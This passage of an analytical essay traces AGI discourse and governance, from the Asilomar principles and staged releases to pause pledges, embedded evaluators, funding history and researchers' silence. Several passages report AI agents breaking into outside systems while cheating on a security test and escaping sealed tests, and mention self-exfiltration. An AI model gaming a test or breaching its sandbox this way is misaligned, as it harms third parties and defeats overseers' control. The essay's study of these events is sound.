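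The signatures show that the principles were popular, but it is harder to find a researcher who made a different decision because of them. Blue and Hogan (2024) say in *Getting democracy wrong* that the list set the agenda for later ethical frameworks. It came before most of them, but the organisers had compiled it from existing proposals. Lin, who called it a kind of "meta-analysis", mentioned earlier efforts by Stanford, the White House and an engineers' association. Later lists may resemble it because they drew on the same material.

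Some early critics wanted the list to demand more. Hibbard (2017) objected in *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means* that the two principles on transparency cover only harm that AI has already caused and decisions in court. He wanted developers to be open about what advanced systems are for and how they work. Eleven voters in 100 could easily have removed such a demand from the list.

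The biologists who met at Asilomar in 1975 produced rules with far more force. As Blue and Hogan recount, about 140 scientists, with a few lawyers and journalists, agreed on conditions for resuming experiments they had suspended, such as physical barriers to keep altered organisms inside the laboratory. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, turned these conditions into guidelines for the research it paid for, so a biologist who ignored them could lose a grant. The companies that build the largest AI systems pay for their own research, and no funder has a similar hold over them. Lin saw a further obstacle in the lack of licensing. Doctors, lawyers and architects need a licence that a professional body can take away, but anyone who can write code can work on AI.

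### Publication norms

OpenAI could enforce a norm on itself by withholding a model. In February 2017, a month after Asilomar, a workshop in Oxford discussed how criminals and governments might misuse AI. The report that followed in 2018, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, suggested that researchers assess the risks of some work before publishing it and consider sharing it with fewer people. Its authors included Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, who worked at OpenAI and had both been at Asilomar. Two months later, OpenAI wrote in its charter that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce how much it published.

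In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue almost any opening sentence with several paragraphs of plausible text. The company feared that people would use the model for fake news, spam and impersonation, so it released only a small version at first. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model, about twelve times the size of the first, in November. Between releases OpenAI looked for signs of misuse and let some outside researchers study the model. It presented this staged release as an experiment in how to handle more capable systems later.

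Many researchers disliked the experiment. Some called it a publicity stunt, since newspapers soon described a machine too dangerous to release. Others complained that academics could not check claims about a model they did not have. In August two recent graduates of Brown University published a copy they had trained themselves, which showed that one laboratory's restraint achieves little when others can repeat its work cheaply. OpenAI said in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, which may mean that the delay worked or that GPT-2 was never very dangerous.

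Staged release of this kind did not become a rule for the field. OpenAI sold access to its next model, GPT-3, in 2020 and never published the model itself. By then withholding it also protected a product, so it is hard to separate safety motives from commercial ones. Other companies, including Meta and several in China, went on publishing powerful models for anyone to download.

Conferences can shape research norms because researchers' careers depend on the papers they accept. In 2018 Brent Hecht and other computer scientists proposed that peer reviewers should expect authors to describe the likely harms of their work as well as its benefits. NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, adopted a version of this proposal for 2020. Authors had to add a statement on the broader impact of their research, including its ethical aspects and its consequences for society. They could write that a discussion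 of broader impact did not apply to their work, and reviewers could not reject a paper because of the statement alone.

The separate requirement lasted one year. In 2021 the conference replaced it with a checklist on which authors state, among many other things, whether they have discussed possible negative effects on society. They may answer no. The question is now routine, and a theorist can answer it in seconds. The AGI debate also had little influence on the original rule, since the arguments that preceded it were mostly about facial recognition, surveillance and biased software.

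### The pledge to pause

The laboratories' own safety policies are more closely connected to the debate about extinction. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed, but the laboratories did not pause. That September Anthropic, founded by Amodei and other former OpenAI staff, adopted a Responsible Scaling Policy that promised a pause only under certain conditions. The policy defined levels of dangerous capability, loosely modelled on biosafety levels, and the safeguards each level required. If a model's abilities outran the safeguards, Anthropic would stop training more powerful models until the safeguards caught up.

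OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon published their own policies, encouraged by governments that were holding international summits on AI safety. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they would set themselves.

Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, calls such promises "if-then commitments" and concedes that they are often vague and poorly justified. Holden Karnofsky had led Open Philanthropy and soon afterwards joined Anthropic, where his wife is president. He argues that rigorous risk management methods might take decades to develop, so companies should publish a rough policy early and improve it, as they do with their products. He thinks critics should worry less about rigour and more about how often companies revise their policies and whether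 they resolve open questions.

Anthropic's February 2026 revision of its safety policy exposed the weak point in this argument. The new policy relied on published safety plans and risk reports. As Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), it also dropped the promise to pause development whenever safeguards were inadequate, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. OpenAI had similarly said in 2025 that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards.

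There is a reasonable case for the change, because if one careful company stops and its rivals do not, the most advanced systems will come from less careful companies, and the world may be no safer. But the new condition removes the promise when a race is close. If two companies are level, neither has a significant lead, so a rule like Anthropic's would require neither to stop, even if each would gladly do so if the other did. The Asilomar participants foresaw this problem and, in their fifth principle, asked teams to cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety, but they did not explain how. A company can improve a product by changing it when it causes trouble, but people value a promise to pause only if the company will keep it when doing so is expensive.

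### Evaluators inside the companies

The next round of pledges followed security incidents and public warnings in the summer of 2026. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had reached other organisations' real systems from tests that were supposed to be sealed. More than a thousand employees of AI companies called that month for an option to slow down, and researchers who left Anthropic spoke publicly of existential threats.

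On 12 September Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", that proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination within the industry on the speed of development, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first. The news agency ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) that Altman agreed the industry should pace itself and pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators. Musk posted "Dario is right". A company can let in an evaluator without waiting for its rivals, which is presumably why both companies committed to the first step so quickly. Neither pledge requires the company to slow development.

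Both men had spoken at Asilomar nine years earlier, Amodei on a panel about technical research and Altman on one about AI and law. The Future of Life Institute's *Participants & Attendees* lists Amodei as a research scientist at OpenAI and Altman as one of its founders. In 2026 they made their promises in public, as the heads of rival companies. Once Amodei had committed Anthropic, OpenAI would have looked less careful if it had stayed silent. But OpenAI had just had a serious accident, and both companies were facing calls for regulation, so OpenAI might have invited outsiders in even without the essay. Altman's quick answer suggests that the essay at least determined the timing and form of OpenAI's pledge.

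Outside evaluators ordinarily test a finished model shortly before its release. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, an embedded evaluator would have roughly the same access as an employee and could watch training, question staff and study how the company builds and deploys its models. This could help show whether an incident was an isolated failure or part of a wider problem.

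By October, Anthropic had named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work, and Anthropic will pay for it directly. The two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025, and each expects to invest at least a billion dollars in AI safety over five years. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratories they assess, and Accenture appears not to meet that standard. Anthropic is also discussing trials with nonprofit organisations that would use their own money.

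OpenAI had not yet named its outside assessors. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported that the company was "actively finalizing contracts" with them and promised details within weeks. OpenAI had also just fired three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were really fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, and Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed this. Whoever is right, embedded evaluators learn much less if staff fear being fired for talking to them.

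Even an independent evaluator with full access would face technical limits. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of human control over AI, told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that test results are hard to apply outside the test setting. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, said researchers had not worked out how to evaluate even the simplest AI well, and that groups of interacting agents add many more sources of variation. Watching a model's training may help, since an evaluator would see more than the model's answers on one day, but no one has yet shown how much.

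### Reputation and accountability

Critics of voluntary norms think the norms mainly protect the people who write them. Blue and Hogan argue that the Asilomar process let the developers of AI define the public debate, kept everyone else out, and strengthened industry's control over regulation. They are right that the institute chose the guests and that the public had no vote. They also point out that many organisers of the biologists' meetings returned to Asilomar in 2000 for a workshop, which concluded that the 1975 approach no longer suited even biology, partly because commercial interests had grown so large. Their claim that the AI conference dwelt on ways to circumvent regulation has weaker support. The session on law was about how to update legal systems and treaties to keep pace with AI, and its speakers included the head of the American Civil Liberties Union.

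Lin defended norms without denying their weakness. He told Gizmodo that the United States had never signed the treaty banning anti-personnel landmines but kept to it anyway, because breaking such a strong norm would do too much political damage. The example is weaker now, since the United States sent landmines of this type to Ukraine in 2024. But the norm restrained American policy for years, and critics of the decision could cite a clear standard that the government had broken.

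The Asilomar principles also gave critics a standard to cite, though a vague one. The 2023 letter calling for a pause quoted principle 20, on managing advanced AI with "commensurate care and resources", and said that nobody was doing so. Any laboratory could answer that its own care was commensurate. Anthropic's original promise to pause was much easier to hold against the company because it described what Anthropic would do and when, so reporters could see in February 2026 exactly what had been removed. This gives companies a reason to prefer vague promises, much as the 90 per cent rule did at Asilomar. A company may also be more inclined to rewrite a precise pledge before it applies.

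Outsiders also need to be able to check whether a company has kept its word, because a broken promise that nobody can detect does not harm the company's reputation. In 2023 leading laboratories promised to let Britain's AI Safety Institute test their models. Haven (2024), in *The US Government's AI Safety Gambit*, found that Anthropic and Google DeepMind had done so by June 2024, but could not establish whether OpenAI had given access to any model before its release. Embedded evaluators could make broken promises easier to detect, so the pledge involving them may be more useful than most earlier ones.

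Anthropic has called testing under its own policy insufficient because it depends on "self-governance decisions made by single, private sector actors". It wanted broadly trusted tests that apply to every developer of the most advanced systems, like those for food, medicines and aircraft. The embedded evaluators do not yet meet that standard. Anthropic accepts that the rules for their access, funding and reporting are still unsettled, so it is unclear whether an evaluator who found a broken promise would be free to tell the public.

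## How public talk about AGI moves money and talent

The laboratories that make these pledges exist because investors and donors funded AGI research years before anyone could sell the results. Public talk about AGI helped persuade some of them to do so. It can also help persuade funders to stop, and many British researchers believe it did in the 1970s.

### How a promise can come true

The sociology of expectations is the study of how forecasts about a technology affect its development. In 1993, the sociologist Harro van Lente described a typical sequence. Researchers promise a result in public, and funders who believe them provide money. The researchers then have to show their funders progress, so they set milestones, hire staff and turn down other work. Competitors start similar projects for fear of falling behind. With so many capable people pursuing it, the goal looks more realistic,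 and funders believe the next promise more easily. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) summarises this research as showing that promising a technology attracts the investment, talent and legitimacy that make the promise more likely to come true.

Computer chips are a common example of a forecast that helped bring about what it predicted. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, predicted that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling at a regular rate. Chip makers planned around his forecast because each expected its competitors to meet it, and for decades they roughly did. They still had to work out how to make smaller components. Funding pays for attempts but doesn't guarantee that they succeed, and repeated failure can have the opposite effect. Funders lose faith, researchers leave and progress slows, which seems to prove the funders right.

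### The Lighthill report and the televised debate

Around 1970 the University of Edinburgh was Britain's most important centre for AI research. Donald Michie, who had founded the work there, wanted to build intelligent robots. The Science Research Council, the main public funder of British university science, had helped to pay for his department. According to *Brain boxes* (Bushell, 2025), the council was worried by the early 1970s that British AI research was not delivering what researchers had promised. It asked Sir James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician known for his work on fluids, to review the field. In his report, reproduced in Chilton Computing's *Lighthill Report*, he offered only a lay person's personal view after two months of reading and talking to specialists.

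Lighthill divided the field into three categories. Category A was advanced automation, meaning machines for particular jobs such as reading handwriting. Category C used computers to model the brain and nervous system. He thought both had clear aims and had made respectable progress, though less than people had expected. Category B was supposed to connect the other two, and consisted mainly of building robots that imitated human abilities without doing useful work. He found its results the most disappointing, and argued that without it funders could treat A and C as separate subjects. He also thought public enthusiasm was already steering research badly. He suspected that researchers built robots partly because robots fascinate people, and asked whether scientists had a duty to "minister to the public's general penchant for robots".

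The council may have partly made up its mind before Lighthill started. *What is science for?* (Agar, 2020) uses Lighthill's papers to show that the council gave him a "preliminary steer". It also traces the report's criticisms to a principle Lighthill held throughout his career, that the best research stays close to practical problems. In *Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh University* (Howe, 2007), a later head of the department recalls that the council ordered the review after learning how badly Edinburgh's senior staff got on. The historian Thomas Haigh goes further in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, published in Communications of the ACM. He believes that the council already wanted to withdraw money from Michie's laboratory and was looking for a justification.

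The BBC then staged a debate about Lighthill's claims at the Royal Institution in London for its series *Controversy*, in which a speaker defended a contentious thesis against a panel of opponents and took questions from the audience (Cole, 2017). Lighthill argued that the general-purpose robot is a mirage. His opponents were Michie, the psychologist Richard Gregory and John McCarthy, who directed Stanford University's AI laboratory. In his notes, *Outline of Debate Presentation* (1973), McCarthy first objected that Lighthill had overlooked AI's actual subject, which McCarthy took to be the study of intellectual mechanisms, whether or not they had practical uses or resembled anything in a brain. McCarthy (1974) later told the producer that the editing had been fair.

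The dates suggest that the report affected funding more than the broadcast did. Lighthill's text is dated July 1972, and Michie was writing a response by August. The council published the report early in 1973 with comments from Michie and three others. By the time of the debate in June 1973, a date given in the University of Edinburgh's *BBC TV*, the council had been able to act on the report for about a year. The report was also directly connected to grants. According to McCarthy's *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, it was meant to help the council decide which requests for AI money to support. There is no similar evidence connecting the broadcast to funding. The broadcast may have damaged the field's reputation among other academics, but it probably features so often in histories of AI because people can still watch it.

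Accounts of what followed differ. Bushell writes that money for basic AI research in Britain dried up quickly. In the announcement of a talk, *The Lighthill Report on Artificial Intelligence*, Bundy (2019), who had joined Edinburgh in 1971, blames the report for a drastic cut in AI funding across the world. Williams (2024) calls the following years a lean time and notes that Edinburgh's AI department had only four academic staff by 1979. That number exaggerates the report's effect, because the university had moved Michie into a separate unit in 1974, another senior researcher had left for Sussex, and two more moved to the computer science department in 1979.

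The claim about the rest of the world is weaker still. In 1973 the US Congress barred the military's research agency, then the largest funder of AI, from paying for work without a direct military purpose. Congress did this because it was worried about the Pentagon's power over universities, not because of Lighthill. Haigh also found that membership of the main American interest group for AI rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in 1978. People were therefore not abandoning AI in large numbers, although membership doesn't measure funding, and the best-known laboratories may have suffered while the field as a whole grew.

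In a 1982 letter quoted by Agar, Lighthill claimed that his report had helped Edinburgh by creating an atmosphere in which good AI work could continue there while Michie "moved to the sidelines". Large-scale British funding returned in 1983 with the Alvey Programme, a government scheme for advanced computing, and the department's academic staff grew from 4 to 15. Howe credits this recovery to the commercial success of expert systems, which are programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. The British government was also responding to Japan, which had announced a national project to build a new generation of intelligent computers. The Japanese project drew on Prolog, a programming language that Edinburgh researchers had developed further while funding was scarce.

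### DeepMind and the Singularity Summit

The Singularity Summit was a yearly conference, first held in 2006, for people who took superintelligence seriously. The Singularity Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, ran it with support from the investor Peter Thiel. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg spoke at the summit in San Francisco in August 2010, shortly before they started DeepMind.

Hassabis has often told how he and Legg sought out Thiel because they needed an investor willing to back an idea that most would find absurd. They met Thiel at a party at his house. Hassabis expected other guests to pitch their companies, so he instead asked why the bishop and the knight are so well balanced in chess. Thiel, a strong player, became interested and invited them back the next day. His investment fund became DeepMind's first major backer.

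The speeches and the investment are documented, but the account of the chess conversation comes from a participant who told it after his company had become famous. Thiel already gave money to the Singularity Institute, so the summit did not convince him that AGI was possible, and Hassabis and Legg already knew each other from University College London. The summit instead gave the two founders access to a rich man who shared their interest. They might have reached him some other way, but in 2010 few investors would have considered a company that had no product and planned to build AGI.

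Fear of AGI also brought DeepMind money. Jaan Tallinn, who was worried about existential risk, became an early investor. Elon Musk said in 2014 that he had invested to keep an eye on AI rather than to make a profit. Google bought the company in January 2014 for a reported 400 million pounds.

### The founding of OpenAI

By then Musk was warning of AI's dangers in public. On 19 November 2014 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, invited him to dinner with two of the company's AI researchers, who tried to reassure him. Metz (2018) reports in *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots* that they did not change Musk's mind. The next year Musk helped found OpenAI, which set out to build superintelligence with safeguards to keep it under control. Metz thinks this aim clearly aligned Musk with Nick Bostrom, whose book Musk had recommended, but their similar views do not prove that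 the book caused Musk to act.

Documents from 2015 give better evidence. In February Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and recommended Bostrom's book. On 25 May he emailed Musk that almost certainly nobody could stop people from developing AI, so it would be good "for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" in the same email, which became public years later through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. In June he proposed a laboratory that would create the first general AI and treat safety as a basic requirement, and Musk agreed.

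These messages show that the founders used the danger as a reason for building AGI before they had a company to advertise. But they are not a neutral record of Altman's motives, since he wanted Musk's money and knew what Musk feared. The emails also show rivalry with Google, which was hiring many of the best researchers. Others who joined may have cared more about the freedom to publish or the chance to work with Ilya Sutskever, a leading researcher who left Google to become a co-founder.

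The founders also understood how useful a public promise could be. In November 2015 Musk urged them to announce a much larger sum than 100 million dollars "to avoid sounding hopeless" beside Google and Facebook. In December they announced pledges of a billion dollars. OpenAI later said that, as a nonprofit, it had raised less than 45 million dollars from Musk and more than 90 million from other donors. The billion-dollar figure had made the laboratory look like a serious competitor while it was recruiting, which is the sequence van Lente described.

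### The case against AGI as a guiding goal

If public promises direct money and careers, it matters which goal people promise. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) argue in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* that AGI is a poor choice. They describe six "traps" that keep a field from choosing its goals well, and claim that talk of AGI makes each of them worse.

One trap is an illusion of consensus, because the shared word "AGI" hides disagreement over its definition. The neuroscientist Christopher Summerfield has remarked that nobody really knows what an AGI would look like. Another trap, called "supercharging bad science", occurs when researchers use concepts so vague that almost any result counts as progress. One team, for example, presented a model's ability to link objects with their visual surroundings as evidence of "imagination". A third is presuming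 value-neutrality, which means treating a choice about what is worth having as a technical matter. An example is "universal intelligence", a mathematical definition that Legg helped to develop before he co-founded DeepMind.

The other traps have more to do with resources. In a "goal lottery", researchers adopt a goal because of luck or incentives rather than merit. For instance, they compete for the top score on a popular test because a record brings money and reputation, even if the score poorly predicts how well the system works in practice. "Generality debt" builds up when developers rely on a system's flexibility to put off deciding what it is for. Engineers normally test a product under the conditions in which people will use it, but they cannot do this for a system advertised as working in any environment. In the last trap, "normalized exclusion", a few people set goals that affect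 everyone. OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly agreed that OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate at least 100 billion dollars in profits. Most people whose work such systems might change had no say in that definition. The cost of computing also keeps most universities from pursuing AGI or offering an alternative to it.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want researchers to state specific goals, pursue many of them at once and involve more people in choosing them. Computing power, for example, could go to a wider range of projects. They admit that a better definition of AGI might solve these problems. But they do not think the field should unite behind one goal, and people usually want AGI as a goal because it would unite the field. They also doubt that any definition could separate the words "intelligence" and "general" from the hopes and fears that people use to demand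 more power and money.

Their examples show that the traps exist, but not that AGI makes them worse. Researchers also chase test scores in parts of machine learning where nobody mentions AGI, so someone would have to compare those areas with AGI research. The history they cite also fits poorly with their first recommendation, which is to set specific goals. They regret that researchers neglected neural networks for decades while industry put its money into expert systems. But expert systems had the specific, practical aims that they and Lighthill recommend, and the boom still collapsed in the late 1980s. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and is one of the most useful scientific results of modern AI, came from DeepMind, a company founded to build AGI. These examples weaken their case for specific goals more than their case for pursuing many goals at once.

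### How companies describe the future

A vague goal may attract money partly because it is vague. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, points out that a narrowly defined product such as insulin either works or fails, and is hard to revive after it fails, while the backers of a vague technology can change what they promise. Ordinary hype fades when a product is late or disappointing. What Belsunces Gonçalves calls "deep hype" is about a transformation of civilisation at some unspecified time, so nobody can check the promise now. Venture capitalists, who invest in young companies that may fail but could grow enormously, are used to betting on such futures. If a company also claims to protect humanity, these investors can describe a risky investment as a moral duty.

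This is a theory based on public statements by industry leaders. It explains how people could keep believing in AGI despite repeated delays, but only investors' records from the time could show whether they invested because of that belief or because of ChatGPT's success.

Barkett compares two essays published within weeks of each other in 2024, "The Intelligence Age" by OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, and "Machines of Loving Grace" by Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei. Altman's has about a thousand words and Amodei's about ten times as many, but Barkett finds the same four rhetorical moves in both. Each man denies being a prophet but still makes prophecies. Amodei, for instance, criticizes AI company leaders who talk like prophets, then imagines the defeat of most diseases and a doubling of the human lifespan. Each presents AGI as the next step in history rather than as a choice. Each admits risks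 but fits them into an optimistic story. And each makes companies like his own seem essential to a good outcome without discussing them as businesses.

Barkett concludes that the similarity comes at least partly from the two companies' shared position, because competitors would normally try to sound different. Two essays are thin evidence for this, and the companies are not fully independent, since Anthropic grew out of OpenAI. Barkett accepts that imitation may explain some of the similarity, and that a close reading cannot show whether the essays persuaded anyone.

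### Whether warnings speed up a race

Some critics think that warnings about AGI helped start a race to build it. Saying that a machine could overpower humanity implies that whoever controls it will be extremely powerful, and some listeners will want that power or want to keep it from a rival. In February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky, the best-known person warning of AI catastrophe, had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He credited Yudkowsky with getting many people interested in AGI, helping DeepMind raise money and playing a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have been teasing a critic, but he knew first-hand how OpenAI started.

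The later history of the companies fits the claim, since people who considered AGI dangerous created three more competitors. Altman and Musk started OpenAI partly because they did not trust Google with AGI. Amodei and others left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021, partly over disagreements about safety. Musk signed the open letter calling for a pause in March 2023 and announced his own AI company, xAI, that July.

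The usual reply is that companies would have raced to build AI anyway because it is profitable, and the timing of the early investments supports this. In 2013 Google bought a small company founded by Geoffrey Hinton and two of his students, and Facebook opened its AI laboratory that December. Both moves came before Bostrom's book and the public warnings of 2014, and both companies had uses for software that could recognise images and speech. In 2017 Google researchers working on translation invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Even Musk wanted AI researchers for commercial work. According to Metz, a few weeks after the dinner with Zuckerberg he phoned Yann LeCun, the head of Facebook's laboratory, and asked which top researchers could work on Tesla's self-driving cars.

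Commercial demand explains why companies would eventually build powerful AI, but it explains the timing less well. Google had developed a capable chatbot before ChatGPT appeared but had not released it widely. It rushed out a competitor only after ChatGPT became popular. Fear of superintelligence had helped to create OpenAI, so warnings about it may have brought the commercial race forward, though nobody can say by how much.

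Those who issue warnings also reply that silence would have left safety research without money. Musk's 2015 grants are the clearest example of warnings leading to funding, and by 2018 both DeepMind and OpenAI had research groups working on safety. Hassabis, who thought Musk's views extreme, told Metz that researchers should use the calm years to prepare for more serious times. Companies and donors would probably not have paid for this work if nobody had told them about the danger. But safety research can also speed up commercial development. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, several of them concerned with safety, showed how to train a system on people's judgements of its behaviour. OpenAI later used this method to make ChatGPT helpful and polite enough for the public.

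Warnings about AGI are most likely to encourage a race to build it when the speaker also presents it as inevitable, as both essays that Barkett studied do. In his May 2015 email, Altman's argument for building AGI also depended on the claim that nobody could stop its development. Someone who accepts the danger but thinks development can be stopped has a reason to campaign for a treaty instead.

Talk of an AI race may have a similar effect. At a conference in Palm Springs in March 2018, the writer Sam Harris argued that an arms race in AI might leave researchers too little time to make superintelligence safe. The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied, "This is something you have made up." Few people would now say the race is made up, but a company that hears its rivals are rushing has a reason to rush too, even if they aren't. Chip makers similarly kept to Moore's forecast because each expected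 the others to.

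## Why researchers speak, sign or stay silent

When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he wrote that its developers sincerely think AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade". In Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race*, he says the public rarely hears this so bluntly because many executives and senior researchers choose their words in the press to sound sensible. He hears the same people express fear in private.

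If the departing employee is right, many of the people racing to build AGI may want to slow down without knowing how many of their colleagues agree. But one person's account cannot show how common such fear is, and researchers who doubt the danger can also have reasons to keep quiet.

### What speaking costs

For decades most people knew about dangerous machines mainly from films, so a scientist who raised the subject risked ridicule. Researchers want others to think AI is powerful, because that makes their work important, but they also want to appear sober. Some avoid this conflict by arguing about the definition of AGI or by saying its large effects will come at some unspecified time. Others say that a scientist's job is to do research, not to predict where it leads. Any of these answers may be sincere, and a listener cannot easily tell when one is an evasion.

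Loyalty also keeps people quiet. A doctoral student who says her field could cause a catastrophe is telling her supervisor that his life's work may be harmful. An employee of an AI company who says this also has to explain why she still works there. She may believe the technology is coming anyway and that she can make it safer from the inside, but that is awkward to explain to a reporter.

Large companies usually expect staff to get permission before they give interviews, and some insist on editing a podcast before it comes out. A researcher who causes an alarming headline may keep her job but not get permission again, so careful speakers use technical terms. For instance, "self-exfiltration", which means that an AI system copies itself out of the company's computers, is less likely to cause alarm in a headline than "AI escapes".

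Employees also have a financial reason to stay silent. AI companies pay staff partly in equity, a stake in the company that employees earn, or "vest", over months or years. Someone whose savings are mostly in her employer's shares loses money if her warning lowers the share price, even if nobody punishes her for speaking.

Critics of these warnings mock people who expect AI to end in catastrophe as "doomers", implying that their fear comes from temperament rather than argument. Critics also dismiss the warnings as "hype", meaning that they are really advertising. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns With Warning About Dangers of AI Development* (2026) reports that skeptics suspect AI companies talk about threats to humanity partly to make their products seem all-powerful. An insider who calls her company's model dangerous may therefore be seen as irrational or as promoting the product.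 Coxon felt he had to add that his warning was not a "marketing stunt".

As warnings became respectable, dismissing them became risky too. Since 2023, the heads of the largest laboratories have said publicly that AI could cause human extinction, so an executive who sees no danger has to explain why his rivals do. Complacency looked even worse after July 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic admitted that their models had broken into other organisations' systems. A researcher who finds extinction far-fetched may now hide that opinion if her laboratory recruits people by promising to take safety seriously.

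### How a small difference can keep a group quiet

The economist Timur Kuran coined the term "preference falsification" for misstating one's views in public for fear of social consequences. It can produce pluralistic ignorance, in which people share a view but each believes the others don't. Suppose ten researchers at lunch are all worried about superintelligence, and one jokes about killer robots. Everyone laughs so as not to seem odd. Each knows her own laughter was false but thinks the others' was sincere, so all ten leave more convinced that no one else is worried.

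In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter used a simple model to show why a group might stay silent or suddenly speak up. Each person has a threshold, which is the number of others who must speak before she will. Suppose ten researchers have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9. The researcher with a threshold of 0 speaks first. That is enough for the one with a threshold of 1, and together they are enough for the one with a threshold of 2. This continues until all ten have spoken.

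If the second researcher's threshold rises from 1 to 2, perhaps because she has just applied for a promotion, the first researcher still speaks, but nobody follows because everyone else is waiting for at least two people. One person speaks instead of ten, even though nine of the ten thresholds are unchanged and the average has risen only from 4.5 to 4.6. A visitor would conclude that everyone in the original group was alarmed but only one person in the second group was.

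The model shows why silence is poor evidence that people are calm, and why a field's public mood can change faster than its members' opinions. But it gives every speaker the same influence, whereas a warning from an admired supervisor may count for more than five from strangers, and one from a disliked billionaire may make people less willing to speak. It also assumes that everyone is worried, but in a real group of ten silent researchers, some may be silent because they are not.

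### What researchers think their colleagues believe

The story told at Asilomar in 2017, about a postdoctoral researcher and his professor who each studied AI safety in secret, is a small example of pluralistic ignorance, but it is third-hand. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) provides much better evidence that AI researchers misjudge one another's views. It reports a survey of people who work on natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language, conducted in May and June 2022, six months before ChatGPT was released. Respondents said whether they agreed with each of about thirty statements and predicted what share of the field would agree, choosing one of five ranges from 0–20 to 80–100 per cent. The analysis covers 327 people who had recently published at least two papers in the field's main venues, about 5 per cent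 of everyone who had done so.

Respondents' largest mistake was about scaling, the practice of improving AI by giving existing methods more data and computing power. On average, they predicted that 47 per cent would agree that scaling could solve practically any important problem in the field, but only 17 per cent did. They also underestimated how many colleagues wanted to use more ideas from neighbouring disciplines (82 per cent, against a predicted 53) and how many thought the field focused too much on scores on standard tests (88 per cent, against 65). People who called themselves completely confident in their predictions made the largest errors on average.

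Mistaken beliefs about colleagues' opinions can shape a field. Michael and colleagues give the example of a young researcher who avoids a topic she thinks important because she expects reviewers to reject it. If most reviewers privately share her opinion, she has avoided the topic unnecessarily.

On AGI, however, researchers in 2022 disagreed and, as a group, seemed to know it. In the survey, 58 per cent agreed that understanding AGI and its risks and benefits should be a significant priority for the field, and 57 per cent agreed that recent progress was a significant step towards it. Respondents' predictions of their colleagues' answers were similarly divided.

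Both results need some caution. People who don't know what their colleagues think will probably choose the middle range, so as a group they will look well informed when the field is evenly split and badly wrong when it is lopsided. Predictions about scaling varied widely, so many respondents may have been unsure rather than firmly mistaken. The difference may matter little to the young researcher, since uncertainty about her colleagues' views can also keep her quiet.

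The sample could also exaggerate the errors. Respondents predicted the views of the whole field, but the survey recorded only the views of those who answered. Americans made up 58 per cent of respondents but only 35 per cent of the members of the field's main association, and over a third of respondents had heard about the survey on Twitter. Still, the prediction about scaling would be correct only if the other 95 per cent of the field agreed with the statement at nearly three times the rate of those who answered. The opinions are also out of date, because language models have improved greatly since 2022. A similar survey asking employees of the large laboratories what they fear and what they think their colleagues fear would test Coxon's claim directly.

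### How open letters lower the cost

An open letter can help when researchers are waiting for each other to speak. In the example where only one researcher speaks, suppose an organiser privately asks all ten to sign a letter and promises to publish it only if at least three do. Two of the researchers will each speak if two others do, so they can sign safely. The researcher who needs no company also signs, which makes three names, and the letter is published. The researcher with a threshold of 3 then adds her name, followed by the one with a threshold of 4, and so on until all ten have signed.

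Employees of Google and OpenAI gave this reasoning in a 2026 letter about military uses of AI. They accused the American government of pressing each company to drop its ethical limits by making it fear that the other would give in. They wrote that this strategy "only works if none of us know where the others stand", as quoted in TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*.

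The Future of Life Institute also gathered signatures in advance for its pause letter of 22 March 2023, personally approaching researchers and people in industry. Hundreds had signed before the letter appeared. But the published list at first included people who had not signed, among them Yann LeCun, who rejected the letter's premise. The list is meant to show undecided researchers which of their colleagues agree, so a false name is misleading as well as embarrassing.

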